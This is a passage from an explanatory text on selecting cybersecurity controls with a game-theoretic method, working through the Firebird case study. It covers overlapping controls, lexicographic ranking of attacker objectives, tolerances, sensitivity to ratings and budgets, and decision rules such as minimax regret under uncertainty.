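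Cornford and colleagues distinguish between a measure's "solo" effect, which is what it would achieve by itself, and its "delta" effect, which is what it adds to the measures already chosen. Information flow enforcement (AC-4) has a solo effect of 0.5 on the confidentiality of Firebird's database. It raises the score from 0.5 to 0.75 when added to input validation alone, but only from 0.9 to 0.95 when added to both input validation and least privilege, so its delta effect falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

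### When controls fail together

Multiplying the gaps is correct only if the controls fail independently, meaning that an attack which gets past one is no more or less likely to get past the other. Suppose two controls face the same 100 attacks, and one stops 50 of them while the other stops 80. Three cases are possible:

- If they fail independently, the first control lets 50 attacks through and the second stops 80% of those. Ten attacks succeed, so the combined effectiveness is 0.9.
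- If they overlap completely, the 50 attacks that the weaker control stops are all among the 80 that the stronger one stops. Twenty attacks succeed, and the combined effectiveness is 0.8.
- If they overlap as little as possible, the weaker control stops all 20 attacks that get past the stronger one. No attacks succeed, and the combined effectiveness is 1.

The formula's 0.9 is therefore only one possible value in a range from 0.8 to 1, and the analyst can't tell from the two ratings which value is correct.

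Security controls often overlap because they rely on the same thing. Access enforcement and least privilege both depend on the system's record of who may do what, so someone who logs in with a stolen administrator account gets past both. If a manager has given a clerk too many permissions, least privilege has failed, and access enforcement will allow everything those permissions cover. Each control rates 0.5 for the confidentiality of the interface, so the formula scores the pair at 0.75, but if they overlapped completely the score would be 0.5. The dependency rule stops the department from installing access enforcement without least privilege, but it doesn't change how the formula scores the pair.

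Complete overlap would remove most of the differences in Firebird's matrix. Each combination would score only as high as its best control in each column, and Combos 3, 4 and 5 would have identical rows. The department could then choose Combo 3 for 8 units instead of 12 or 14. So a third control is worth buying only if it stops some attacks that the first two miss.

An analyst can look for overlap by listing what each control needs to work, such as user accounts, encryption keys, a particular server or one supplier's list of known threats. Anything listed under two controls could make both fail. Security tests can then show how much the overlap matters. If two controls fail independently, and one misses 50 of 100 simulated attacks while the other misses 20, about 10 attacks should get past both. If 18 get past both, the controls share a weakness.

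The analyst can also correct the score to account for shared failures. OMG's *Simplistic treatment of probability* (2021), an issue report about a modelling language for risk analysis, includes a formula for the chance that two things fail together. It subtracts the probability of a shared failure from each individual failure probability, multiplies the results, and adds the shared probability back. The two controls above have failure probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. If the probability of a shared failure is 0.1, both fail with probability (0.4 × 0.1) + 0.1 = 0.14, which lowers their combined effectiveness from 0.9 to 0.86. The drawback is that the analyst also has to estimate the probability of a shared failure.

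### When controls need or hinder each other

The formula can also score a combination too low. Audit records protect little if nobody reads them, and a reviewer can do nothing without records. If an analyst rates each control by what it would achieve alone, both get 0 and the pair scores 1 − (1 × 1) = 0, however well they work together. If the analyst instead rates each as though the other were present, say at 0.8, the pair scores 0.96, but either control also scores 0.8 without the other, even though it would then achieve little or nothing.

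Dependencies solve only part of this problem. Ravenclaw's rules require an audit policy before audit review (AU-6), but they don't require the system to generate audit records (AU-12). One of the two sample combinations that Léveillé and Jaskolka print for Ravenclaw includes AU-6 without AU-12. It also includes session audit (AU-14), so the reviewers would probably have something to read, but the rules don't guarantee that.

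The analyst can easily find controls that work only as a pair by asking what each control would stop if it were the only one installed. If a control would stop nothing, the analyst needs to identify its partner. The simplest solution is to treat the two as a single control, with one rating and their combined cost. Alternatively, the analyst can make each control require the other and give the whole rating to one of them. Both solutions score the pair correctly and prevent a combination from including one control without the other.

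Controls can also interfere with each other. Encrypting messages can prevent a filter from inspecting them, so installing both controls may make the filter useless. Cornford and colleagues note that a measure may introduce new risks, but Léveillé and Jaskolka's ratings can't go below 0, and a harmful combination still gets a higher score than either control alone. The analyst can exclude a badly conflicting pair from the list, but would have to enter a lower score by hand for a partial conflict.

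### When controls counter different threats

A more basic problem is that Firebird applies DDP's formula to a different kind of column. In DDP, each column is one failure mode, so the formula combines measures that all act on the same problem. *strideSEA* (2025), another security method based on DDP, also gives each risk its own column. In Firebird, each column pairs an asset with a security objective, and several unrelated threats may endanger the same pair.

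For example, input validation protects the confidentiality of the database against SQL injection, and least privilege protects it against employees who look at records they don't need. Combo 3 contains both controls and scores 0.9. But least privilege isn't listed as a defence against SQL injection, so it doesn't stop the half of those attacks that input validation misses. If the two threats are equally common, the average protection is (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65. This is lower than even the 0.8 for complete overlap, because each control works against only one of the two threats.

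Combining controls separately for each threat can change which combination looks best. The next table does this for the confidentiality of the interface, where all four controls rate 0.5. Each control counts only against the threats the analyst matched it with.

| Threat to the interface's confidentiality | Combo 4 | Combo 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands arrive from unknown sources | 0 | 0.5 |
| Someone enters improper or malicious commands | 0.5 | 0.5 |
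| An employee freely uses and changes features | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Average of the three | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| Score in the game matrix | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Combos 4 and 5 tie in the game matrix because each has three controls rated 0.5. But Combo 4 has two controls against employees and none against commands from unknown sources, while Combo 5 has one control against each threat. Combo 5 has the higher average unless the threat from employees is more than twice as common as the threat from unknown sources. It also does better if the analyst compares only their weakest points, which requires no estimate of how common the threats are.

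The analyst could fix this without changing the rest of the method by giving every threat its own column. Firebird would then have nine columns with ratings instead of four, and the analyst would have to rate each control against each threat. The extra work could change the final choice. If the attacker's first objective is the confidentiality of the interface, the published matrix leaves Combos 4 and 5 tied and the second objective decides between them, while separate columns would put Combo 5 ahead on the first objective.

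## Ranking the attacker's objectives and picking a combination

Firebird's choice is mostly between Combo 4, which best protects the interface's integrity, and Combo 5, which does at least as well everywhere else. In the sixth and last step, the analyst decides which columns matter most by predicting what an attacker will want.

### Forming an attacker profile

The attacker profile ranks one or more attacker objectives. Each objective is a set of asset and security-objective pairs that the attacker seems equally likely to target. Léveillé and Jaskolka suggest two ways to draw up the ranking. The analyst can trace where the most critical information flows and count the threats to each asset, then give a high rank to the assets that stand out. Or, if the organisation has already rated the risk of each threat, the analyst can start the ranking with the pairs that high-risk threats endanger.

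They assume Firebird's profiles, but the first suggestion can be tried on its threat model. The interface faces three threats, each of which endangers both its confidentiality and its integrity. The database faces two, only one of which endangers its integrity. An analyst who goes by the counts would therefore put the interface first and choose Combo 4, which totals 1.843 for the interface's confidentiality and integrity, against 1.747 for Combo 5. An analyst who goes by critical information would put the database first, because it stores every transaction, and choose Combo 5, which totals 1.9 for the database, against 1.8 for the next best combination.

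Léveillé and Jaskolka recommend combining the two ideas but give no rule for when the two conflict. The information flow is probably the better guide, because a threat count depends partly on how finely someone divided the threats. Splitting one employee threat into two would raise the interface's count without making the interface more attractive to attack.

Risk ratings usually combine how likely an attack is with how much harm it would do, so a pair can rank high because an attack would be disastrous, even if few attackers would try it. A ranking by risk therefore doesn't predict the attacker's behaviour, though it may be a sensible order for protecting the organisation. It also brings back the likelihood estimates that Léveillé and Jaskolka wanted to avoid. Their own description mixes two rankings, one of the objectives the analyst believes are most important and one of those the attacker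 is most likely to target. An analyst should note which one a profile uses, so that a colleague can check it.

One profile rarely fits every attacker. A criminal who sells financial data wants to breach confidentiality, while an employee hiding a theft wants to alter records. The analyst can write a profile for each and play the game once per profile.

### Equal targets and ordered targets

If the analyst puts two pairs in the same attacker objective, their scores add up, so a gain of 0.1 on one pair offsets a loss of 0.1 on the other. If they are in separate objectives, the second pair matters only when there is a tie on the first.

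For example, suppose an attacker is interested in the confidentiality of the database and the integrity of the interface. If the analyst treats the two objectives as equal, Combo 4 wins with a total of 0.9 + 0.968 = 1.868, against 0.95 + 0.872 = 1.822 for Combo 5. If the analyst instead ranks the database's confidentiality first, Combo 5 wins on that objective alone, with 0.95 against 0.9 for Combo 4.

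Grouping therefore requires the analyst to trade the grouped goals one for one. Any other rate would need weights, which are hard to defend. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), which uses a lexicographic rule in software that explains automated classifications, notes that people may easily agree that one goal matters more than another but struggle to justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over 0.67 and 0.33. Ranking works best where the order is obvious, and *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (2021) observes that security goals often have a clear order of importance.

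### The selection rule

Once the profile is ready, the analyst picks a combination as follows:

1. Start with all the valid combinations.
2. For the first attacker objective, add up each combination's effectiveness over the pairs in that objective. The sum is its total effectiveness.
3. Keep only the combinations with the highest total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next attacker objective, using only the combinations still on the list. Stop when one combination is left or the objectives run out.
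5. If several combinations are left, choose the cheapest.

In symbols, let *S*₀ be the set of valid combinations and *T*ₖ(*c*) the total effectiveness of combination *c* on the *k*th attacker objective. Each round then keeps

*S*ₖ = { *c* in *S*ₖ₋₁ : *T*ₖ(*c*) = the highest *T*ₖ of any combination in *S*ₖ₋₁ }.

The fifth step comes from CSAT, Léveillé and Jaskolka's software. The method treats all the remaining combinations as equally good, but CSAT lists only the cheapest, including any ties.

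The rule is standard. The UK government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) calls it lexicographic elimination, and optimisation software can apply it automatically. Gurobi, a commercial solver, makes one pass for each priority level and adds together any objectives on the same level, according to *Multiple Objectives*, part of its documentation.

Under this rule, the analyst spends the budget on the first attacker objective and uses only what is left for later ones. Adding a control never lowers a score, so the analyst keeps buying controls that improve the score for the first objective, even slightly, until no affordable control would improve it further.

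### Four profiles for Firebird

Léveillé and Jaskolka play the Firebird game against four profiles:

- **Scenario 1:** the confidentiality of the database and of the interface, equally.
- **Scenario 2:** all six pairs, equally.
- **Scenario 3:** the confidentiality of the interface, then its integrity.
- **Scenario 4:** the integrity of the database, then the confidentiality of the database and the integrity of the interface, equally.

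The table gives the total effectiveness in each round. A dash means that the combination was already out.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3, first round | Scenario 3, second round | Scenario 4, first round | Scenario 4, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combo 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 | – | 0.9 | – |
| Combo 2 | 1.5 | 3.29 | 0.75 | – | 0.95 | 1.59 |
| Combo 3 | 1.65 | 3.39 | 0.75 | – | 0.9 | – |
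| Combo 4 | 1.775 | 3.643 | 0.875 | **0.968** | 0.9 | – |
| Combo 5 | **1.825** | **3.647** | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0.95 | **1.822** |

In Scenario 1, Combo 5 is the best choice because information flow enforcement (AC-4) protects the confidentiality of both assets, while access enforcement (AC-3) protects only the interface's. Combo 5 omits AC-3, so only least privilege (AC-6) stops employees from tampering with the interface's features, and AC-6 rates Low for integrity. Léveillé and Jaskolka accept this risk because the attacker in this profile has no interest in integrity.

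Combo 5 also wins Scenario 2, but by only 0.004. Compared with Combo 4, it gains 0.05 on each of the database's two scored pairs and loses 0.096 on the interface's integrity. Availability makes no difference, since every combination scores 0 for it. The ratings are rough labels, so a lead this small doesn't mean much. Combo 5 would still win a tie, though, because it costs 12 units and Combo 4 costs 14.

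Léveillé and Jaskolka describe the risk in Scenario 2 as acceptable and the same as in Scenario 1. (They name AC-4 as the missing control, both here and in Scenario 4, but Combo 5 includes AC-4 and lacks AC-3.) The missing control is the same as in Scenario 1, but their reason for accepting the risk no longer applies, because this attacker does target the interface's integrity. The better justification is that the database gains slightly more than the interface loses.

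In Scenario 3, Combos 4 and 5 tie at 0.875 on the interface's confidentiality, and Combo 4 wins the second round on the interface's integrity. But Combo 4 has no control against commands from unknown sources, a gap that a separate column for each threat would have exposed. Léveillé and Jaskolka think this is acceptable given the profile, but those commands endanger the interface's confidentiality and integrity, which are this attacker's objectives. An analyst should therefore check the winning combination against the threat model before accepting it.

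In Scenario 4, AC-4 is the only optional control that improves the database's integrity, so only Combos 2 and 5 remain after the first round. AC-4 and the mandatory input validation together cost 9 units, which leaves 6. Least privilege fits at 3 units, but access enforcement doesn't, because it also requires least privilege and the two together cost 9. The department therefore chooses Combo 5 and again accepts weaker protection for the interface's integrity, even though this time that is part of the attacker's second objective.

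### When the order changes the answer

Suppose the analyst reverses the two objectives in Scenario 4, so that the attacker first targets the confidentiality of the database and the integrity of the interface, and then the integrity of the database. The first-round totals are 1.3, 1.59, 1.74, 1.868 and 1.822 for Combos 1 to 5. Combo 4 wins with the highest total, so the integrity of the database doesn't affect the choice.

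The two orders lead to different purchases, although the amounts gained and lost are similar. Under the original order, the department gains 0.05 on the database's integrity and gives up 0.046 on the other objective. Under the reversed order, it makes the opposite trade. An analyst who isn't sure which order is right has no good reason to prefer either result.

*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* faces the same difficulty. Two of its four goals have a fairly natural order, but the other two don't, so the researchers run their experiments with both orders. Firebird's analyst can do the same with little extra work. If both orders give the same combination, there is no need to choose between them. If they don't, the analyst can try treating the doubtful objectives as equal. For Scenario 4, that means adding up all three pairs, and Combo 5 wins by 2.772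 to 2.768. With a gap that small, the department might as well choose by cost or convenience.

### Why a tiny lead can settle the choice

Combo 4 drops out in the first round of Scenario 4 because it scores 0.9 and the leaders score 0.95. Under a strict order the size of the gap doesn't matter, so Combo 4 would drop out even if it protected both pairs in the second objective perfectly.

Combo 5's lead comes entirely from the analyst's Medium rating of AC-4 for the database's integrity. If that rating were 0.01 instead of 0.5, Combo 5 would score 1 − (0.1 × 0.99) = 0.901 and still beat Combo 4. The result depends only on whether the analyst thinks AC-4 helps the database's integrity at all, which is a lot to rest on one judgement.

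In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) point out that hardly anyone would turn down a house in a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars. This may be one reason strict ranking is uncommon in practice. *Multi-criteria analysis* reports that lexicographic elimination has contributed little to public sector decisions, although the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* still lists lexicographic methods among the alternatives for British civil servants.

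### Treating small differences as ties

The usual remedy is a tolerance, a stated amount below which a difference counts as a tie. In each round, the analyst keeps every combination whose total is within that amount of the highest total. Léveillé and Jaskolka's rule has no tolerance, but an analyst can add one without changing the game matrix. Gurobi's solver lets users set a tolerance for each objective.

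A tolerance makes most sense when the scores are unreliable. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. The employer might treat applicants within three points of each other as equally bright and choose the more experienced one. Effectiveness ratings are at least as rough, so the same reasoning applies.

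With a tolerance of 0.06 on the first objective of Scenario 4, all five combinations remain candidates because each scores at least 0.89 for the integrity of the database. Combo 4 is then chosen because it has the highest score on the second objective, 1.868. The department gives up 0.05 on the first objective to gain 0.046 on the second, which is not a good trade. If the analyst also allows a tolerance of 0.06 on the second objective, Combo 5 ties with Combo 4 on that objective and is chosen because it is cheaper.

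| Tolerance | Scenario 4 | Scenario 4 with its objectives reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Combo 5 | Combo 4 |
| 0.06 on the first objective only | Combo 4 | Combo 5 |
| 0.06 on both objectives | Combo 5, on cost | Combo 5, on cost |

Applying a tolerance to the first objective alone swaps the two results, because the choice then depends on the second objective. The order stops mattering only when the analyst applies the tolerance to both. Combos 4 and 5 then count as equally good, which seems reasonable given such small differences.

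The tolerance should also reflect how many pairs an objective contains. A total over one pair can't exceed 1, but a total over six pairs can reach 6, so a tolerance of 0.06 is much stricter for the larger objective. Dividing each total by its number of pairs puts all the totals on a scale from 0 to 1. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* mentions 0.01 as a tolerance for normalised scores. On Firebird's averages, a tolerance of 0.01 would leave all four published choices unchanged, and Combo 4 would still win the reversed version of Scenario 4.

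### What a tolerance costs in clarity

A tolerance adds a number that the analyst may find hard to justify and that can decide the result. Without it, anyone who has the profile and the game matrix can work out the choice. An analyst who already knows the scores can pick a tolerance that makes a favourite win. For example, the 0.06 above is just large enough to cover the gap of 0.05. *Multi-criteria analysis* warns of unforeseen bias when people set pass marks after seeing how the options score, and the same danger applies to tolerances.

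It is safer to set the tolerance before comparing combinations and to base it on how uncertain the ratings are. For instance, if the analyst can't decide whether AC-4 should rate Medium or Low for database integrity, Combo 5 could score either 0.95 or 0.92. This difference suggests a tolerance of about 0.03, which would leave Combo 5 the winner of Scenario 4.

Tolerances can also make preferences go round in a circle, as Tversky showed. Suppose Firebird's attacker has only one objective, the integrity of the interface, and the analyst applies a tolerance of 0.06 and then chooses by cost. Comparing three of the combinations two at a time gives these results:

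- Combo 1 (0.8, 5 units) beats Combo 3 (0.84, 8 units), because the scores count as tied and Combo 1 is cheaper.
- Combo 3 beats Combo 5 (0.872, 12 units) for the same reason.
- Combo 5 beats Combo 1, because its lead of 0.072 is more than the tolerance.

People don't easily notice when their preferences are circular. Tversky picked eight students whose earlier choices between simple gambles showed signs of circular preferences, and six of them made circular choices in the main experiment. When he explained the idea of consistent preferences to his subjects, they were almost certain that theirs had been consistent.

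The round-by-round procedure still reaches an answer, because it compares every combination with the best one left instead of comparing them in pairs. Manzini and Mariotti use the same kind of elimination to get a single choice out of circular preferences. But the answer can then depend on a combination that nobody chooses. With a budget of 12 units, Combo 5 is affordable and has the best score, 0.872. Combo 1 falls too far below that score and is eliminated, and Combo 3 wins as the cheapest of those left. With a budget of 11 units, Combo 5 is too expensive, so the best score drops to 0.84, and Combo 1 comes within the tolerance and wins on cost. The department therefore switches from an 8-unit combination to a 5-unit one when its budget falls by one unit, although it could afford both under either budget.

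With a tolerance, removing a losing combination can change the winner, which can't happen under the strict rule. An analyst who uses a tolerance should therefore also report the strict result, so the department can see what the tolerance changed.

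## Testing the choice against other ratings and budgets

Combo 5 won Firebird's second scenario by only 0.004, and every number behind that lead was converted from a verbal rating such as Low or Medium. A sensitivity analysis replays the game with other inputs to check whether such a result holds. Léveillé and Jaskolka report that they did this for Firebird's effectiveness values and that the results were not sensitive to them, but they omit the details for lack of space. They published all the ratings, so anyone can repeat the check.

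### How a different value for Low changes the winner

In Scenario 2, where the attacker targets all six pairs equally, Combo 5's only rival is Combo 4, which has access enforcement (AC-3) in place of information flow enforcement (AC-4).

Combo 5 leads by 0.05 on each of the database's two scored pairs, and no Low rating affects either lead. The two combinations tie on the interface's confidentiality. That leaves the interface's integrity, where Combo 4 has one control rated Low and Combo 5 has two. If *L* is the value of Low, their scores on that pair are

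- 1 − 0.04(1 − *L*) for Combo 4, and
- 1 − 0.2(1 − *L*)² for Combo 5.

Adding the 0.1 from the database gives Combo 5's overall lead:

lead = 0.1 − 0.2(1 − *L*)(0.8 − *L*)

With *L* = 0.2, the lead is 0.1 − 0.096 = 0.004, as published. With *L* = 0.1, it is 0.1 − 0.126 = −0.026, so Combo 4 wins by 3.639 to 3.613. The lead is zero when (1 − *L*)(0.8 − *L*) = 0.5, or *L*² − 1.8*L* + 0.3 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.186, so the winner changes there.

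Combo 5 therefore wins only if Low is worth more than 0.186, and an analyst would struggle to justify 0.2 over 0.18. The CVSS scale behind the labels doesn't settle the value. Its low-severity band runs from 0.1 to 3.9, which becomes 0.01 to 0.39 after dividing by ten, so 0.1 fits as well as 0.2.

The same calculation works for the other labels. Combo 4 also wins if Medium is lowered from 0.5 to below 0.463, or if Very High is raised from 0.9 to above 0.908. Combo 5 wins for every value of High, although its lead shrinks to about 0.0025 when High is near 0.756.

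### Which scenarios are safe

Only Scenario 2 is sensitive to the values assigned to the labels. In the other three scenarios, the published winner stays the same for any values between 0 and 1 that keep the labels in order. In Scenario 1, for example, Combos 4 and 5 always tie on the interface's confidentiality, and Combo 5 always has one more useful control for the database's confidentiality.

Changing a label's value changes every rating that uses the label. An analyst may instead have misjudged a single control, so this test changes one rating at a time. Firebird has 16 ratings for the four pairs that face threats, and there are 28 ways to move one of them one step up or down the scale. The table shows how many of these changes would alter the recommendation.

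| Scenario | Recommendation | Can new label values change it? | One-step changes that alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combo 5 | No | 2 of 28 |
| 2 | Combo 5 | Yes | 13 of 28 |
| 3 | Combo 4 | No | 2 of 28 |
| 4 | Combo 5 | No | 0 of 28 |

The results of Scenarios 1 and 3 both depend on AC-3 and AC-4 being tied at Medium for the interface's confidentiality. If the analyst raised AC-3 to High, Combo 4 would win Scenario 1 by 1.85 to 1.825. If the analyst raised AC-4 instead, Combo 5 would win Scenario 3 in the first round. These are the two ratings to discuss with a colleague before buying anything.

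This doesn't help in Scenario 2, because nearly half of the possible one-step changes reverse the result. The analyst might as well treat Combos 4 and 5 as tied and take the cheaper Combo 5.

### The budget curve

Léveillé and Jaskolka also advise replaying the game with different budgets. For Scenario 2, this means listing every combination that respects the dependency rule, in order of cost, including the one that exceeds Firebird's budget of 15 units.

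| Combination | Cost | Total effectiveness | Best choice for a budget of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combo 1 | 5 | 2.7 | 5 to 7 |
| Combo 3 | 8 | 3.39 | 8 to 11 |
| Combo 2 | 9 | 3.29 | Never (dominated by Combo 3) |
| Combo 5 | 12 | 3.647 | 12 to 17 |
| Combo 4 | 14 | 3.643 | Never (dominated by Combo 5) |
| All four controls | 18 | 3.812 | 18 or more |

A combination is dominated if another one costs less and scores at least as well, or costs the same and scores better. Combo 2 costs one unit more than Combo 3 and scores 0.1 less, so a department facing this attacker would have no reason to choose it. As the budget grows, the best available score rises in steps at 5, 8, 12 and 18 units.

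An analyst shouldn't delete the dominated combinations for good, because they are dominated only for this attacker profile. Combo 4 is the best choice in Scenario 3. If the analyst compares the combinations on cost and on each pair separately, none of the six is dominated.

Each step up adds less per unit than the one before. The 3 units that take the department from Combo 1 to Combo 3 add 0.23 per unit, the next 4 add 0.064 per unit, and the last 6 add 0.027 per unit.

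Firebird's budget of 15 lies in the middle of a flat stretch of the curve. The department could give back 3 units and still afford Combo 5. One or two extra units would buy nothing, but 3 would pay for all four controls. An analyst asking for more money should therefore ask for exactly 3 units and say what they would buy. Adding access enforcement to Combo 5 would raise the interface's integrity from 0.872 to 0.974 and its confidentiality from 0.875 to 0.938. Those gains are easier to argue about than a gain of 0.165 in total effectiveness, which has no natural unit. The curve can't show whether the improvement is worth the money.

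The case for 3 more units is also more robust than the choice between Combos 4 and 5. If Low is worth 0.1, Combo 4 is no longer dominated and the staircase gains a small step at 14 units. But increasing the budget from 15 units to 18 still adds 0.166, almost the same as before. With all four controls, the department no longer has to choose between AC-3 and AC-4.

The effort figures are also estimates, so they need the same test. Combo 4 is only one unit under budget. If access enforcement took 8 units of effort instead of 6, Combo 4 would take 16 and exceed the budget, and Combo 5 would replace it as the choice for Scenario 3.

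### Choosing while the numbers stay uncertain

When an analyst can't settle on one rating, they can enter several in the cell and replay the game for each combination, as the 2026 version of the method does. The results are easy to read, but every cell with two ratings doubles the number of combinations. If all 16 of Firebird's cells had two ratings, there would be 65,536 combinations.

Another option is an interval, which gives only the lowest and highest plausible values. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich) uses intervals because the usual approach, which assigns probabilities to possible versions of the game, was too slow for many real applications. Intervals also suit an analyst who doesn't know which value in the range is most likely.

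With an interval, the analyst needs a rule for choosing when different values favour different combinations. Suppose Low could be worth anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Scenario 2 then looks like this:

| | Low = 0.1 | Low = 0.2 | Low = 0.3 | Worst total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combo 4 | 3.639 | 3.643 | 3.647 | **3.639** | 0.030 |
| Combo 5 | 3.613 | 3.647 | 3.677 | 3.613 | **0.026** |

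Maximin picks Combo 4, because its worst total is higher, but minimax regret picks Combo 5. *A Reusable Framework for Robust Approximation Algorithms in the Interval Uncertainty Model* (2026) explains that minimax regret compares each option with the best one in every case and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Combo 4 could fall short by 0.030 if Low turns out to be 0.3, while Combo 5 could fall short by at most 0.026.

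The rules disagree because maximin compares the combinations only by their worst case, which for both is when Low is 0.1, so Combo 5's advantage at the other end of the range doesn't count. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) gives a similar reason for preferring regret, in a game where the defender chooses encryption methods without knowing the attacker's budget. Minimising regret keeps the defender close to the best choice at every plausible budget.

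However, regret depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the analyst is sure that Low is worth no more than 0.2, Combo 4's largest regret falls to 0.004 and it becomes the recommended choice. Widening the range "to be safe" can therefore change the recommendation.

A simpler rule is to use the midpoint of every interval and play the game once. For Firebird the midpoint is 0.2, which gives Combo 5. *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) reports that, in the standard problems of this type, a midpoint choice has at most twice the lowest achievable regret. For most of those problems, finding the lowest regret exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The guarantee may not cover Firebird, because its formula multiplies the gaps that controls leave instead of adding their separate effects.

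The analyst may not need to choose a whole combination at once. *RPM* (Mild, Liesiö and Salo, 2005) presents a method for choosing projects with incomplete information. The method finds every portfolio that no other portfolio dominates, then calculates a "core index" for each project from how often it appears in them. Projects in all of these portfolios are safe to accept and those in none are safe to reject, so only the rest need better data. *Robust Portfolio Modeling for Scenarios-Based Project Appraisal* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2005) presents a companion method that also allows for incomplete information about how likely each scenario is.

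In Firebird's Scenario 2, only Combos 4 and 5 can win when Low is between 0.1 and 0.3. Both contain input validation and least privilege, so the department can start installing those two controls now and wait for better ratings before choosing between AC-3 and AC-4.

### When the controls change but the damage doesn't

A larger test suggests that many close decisions are as harmless as this one. In *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, Fielder, König and colleagues (2017) took 10 controls and 13 vulnerabilities from an earlier case study. An organisation could leave out each control or install it at one of five levels, from a simple configuration to the strictest. Their model solves a small game to find the best way to run each control, then searches for the best affordable plan.

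They calculated the damage from an attack on a target by multiplying its impact, the probability of the attack, and 1 minus the control's effectiveness. They represented effectiveness as a bell curve centred on the best estimate and cut off at 0 and 1, rather than as a fixed number. They also let costs vary, then compared the best plans at five budgets, from 5 to 25, as uncertainty rose from 0% to 25%.

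The best plan often changed with the level of uncertainty. With a budget of 10, for instance, it used controls 1, 3 and 9 when uncertainty was 10% or less. Control 7 replaced control 9 at 15% and 20%, and control 10 replaced control 7 at 25%. But expected damage, on a scale from 0 to 100, stayed between 26 and 29. With a budget of 25, it stayed between 13.2 and 14.2. The budget affected expected damage far more than the uncertainty did, since damage was mostly between 35 and 45 with a budget of 5.

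Controls 1 and 3 appeared in the best plan at every budget and level of uncertainty. Fielder and colleagues suggest starting with such recurring controls, which they compare with the short list in the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme. Using the core index leads to much the same advice.

Results were least stable at the smallest budget, partly because few plans fit it and a small rise in cost could push a good one over the limit. Fielder and colleagues also warn that a larger set of controls, with more overlap, could give less consistent plans. Because random errors in different ratings partly cancel out, their test shows little about an analyst who overrates every control. That analyst's estimate of the expected damage would be too low, even if the plan hardly changed.

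### Uncertain controls along an attack path

In *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, Zhang and Malacaria (2025) compared several ways of choosing under uncertainty. They used attack graphs, which map the steps an attacker could take. Each node is a level of access, such as control of a router, and each link is an exploit that leads from one level to another. The attacker follows links from the outside network to a target such as a database.

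Every link has a probability of success, and each control on that link multiplies the probability by a number between 0 and 1. A lower number means a stronger control, the reverse of Firebird's scale. Multiplying the probabilities along a route gives the chance of completing it. The defender assumes the attacker will take the route most likely to succeed, and looks for the set of controls within budget that makes this route as hard as possible.

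Zhang and Malacaria give each control an interval instead of a single number. With 50% uncertainty, a control with a midpoint of 0.4 could have any value from 0.2 to 0.6. A computer generates hundreds of random cases by drawing a value for every control from its interval, then looks for a set of controls that does well across them. Regret is the risk under the chosen controls divided by the lowest risk achievable in that case, so a regret of 1 means the choice was perfect.

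In one example, the budget covers two controls. Controls 2 and 3, each with a midpoint of 0.3, protect every route, and so do controls 1 and 4, each with a midpoint of 0.4. With 10% uncertainty, controls 2 and 3 are always better, so their regret is 1. With 50% uncertainty, their values might be 0.45 each while the others' are 0.2, so their regret is 0.45 / 0.2 = 2.25. Controls 2 and 3 are still the better choice, because the other pair could do four times as badly as the best (0.6 / 0.15).

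The study also introduces a rule called min-product, which picks the controls with the lowest product of risks across all the cases. A product is less sensitive to high risks than an average is, although Zhang and Malacaria argue the opposite. Halving a tiny risk lowers the product as much as halving a large one. Suppose one set of controls has risks of 0.01 and 0.5 in two cases, and another has 0.1 in both. The first set has the lower product, 0.005 against 0.01, even though its average risk is more than twice as high.

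It still did well in the researchers' experiments. They generated 20 random graphs for each of four sizes, gave every control a midpoint between 0.2 and 0.6, and set the budget at 70% of the cost of all the controls. For each rule that needed sample cases, they used 500 to choose the controls, and they tested the choices on another 1,000. The table shows the attacker's average chance of success with 50% uncertainty.

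| Rule for choosing controls | 50 nodes, 3 layers | 50 nodes, 5 layers | 100 nodes, 5 layers | 100 nodes, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of each interval | 0.223 | 0.0710 | 0.154 | 0.0223 |
| Minimax regret | 0.206 | 0.0629 | 0.139 | 0.0191 |
| Min-product | 0.206 | 0.0622 | 0.136 | 0.0191 |
| Every control at its weakest | 0.245 | 0.0999 | 0.163 | 0.0257 |
| Strongest controls, wherever they are | 0.647 | 0.418 | 0.499 | 0.112 |

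On average across the graphs, min-product cut the risk by 5.8% to 11.6% compared with the midpoint rule, and minimax regret cut it by 5.7% to 9.9%. Assuming the worst about every control gave worse results than using midpoints, so it isn't a safe substitute for an uncertainty analysis.

Picking the strongest controls without regard to their place in the graph left about three to six times as much risk as the midpoint rule, the largest difference in the table. Knowing which controls block which routes reduced risk far more than a better way of handling doubtful ratings did. Firebird's game matrix contains no routes, so its analyst would probably gain more from checking the threat model than from refining the intervals.

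The test favors the rules that use sample cases, because its 1,000 cases came from the same intervals as the 500 used for choosing. A control's real effectiveness may lie outside the analyst's interval. On this study's scale, the evidence on MFA runs from about 0.01 to 0.69, a range nearly twice as wide, relative to its midpoint, as the intervals in the test. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) uses the same kind of graph to test how well AI language models choose controls. It accepts that nobody can determine a control's exact effectiveness, and calls a set of controls "optimal" only under the numbers it assumes.

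Handling many cases also takes computing time. On a laptop, minimax regret took a median of 10 minutes for graphs with 1,000 nodes and 100 cases, and about three times as long with 500 nodes and 500 cases. Min-product was generally faster, except on the largest problems.

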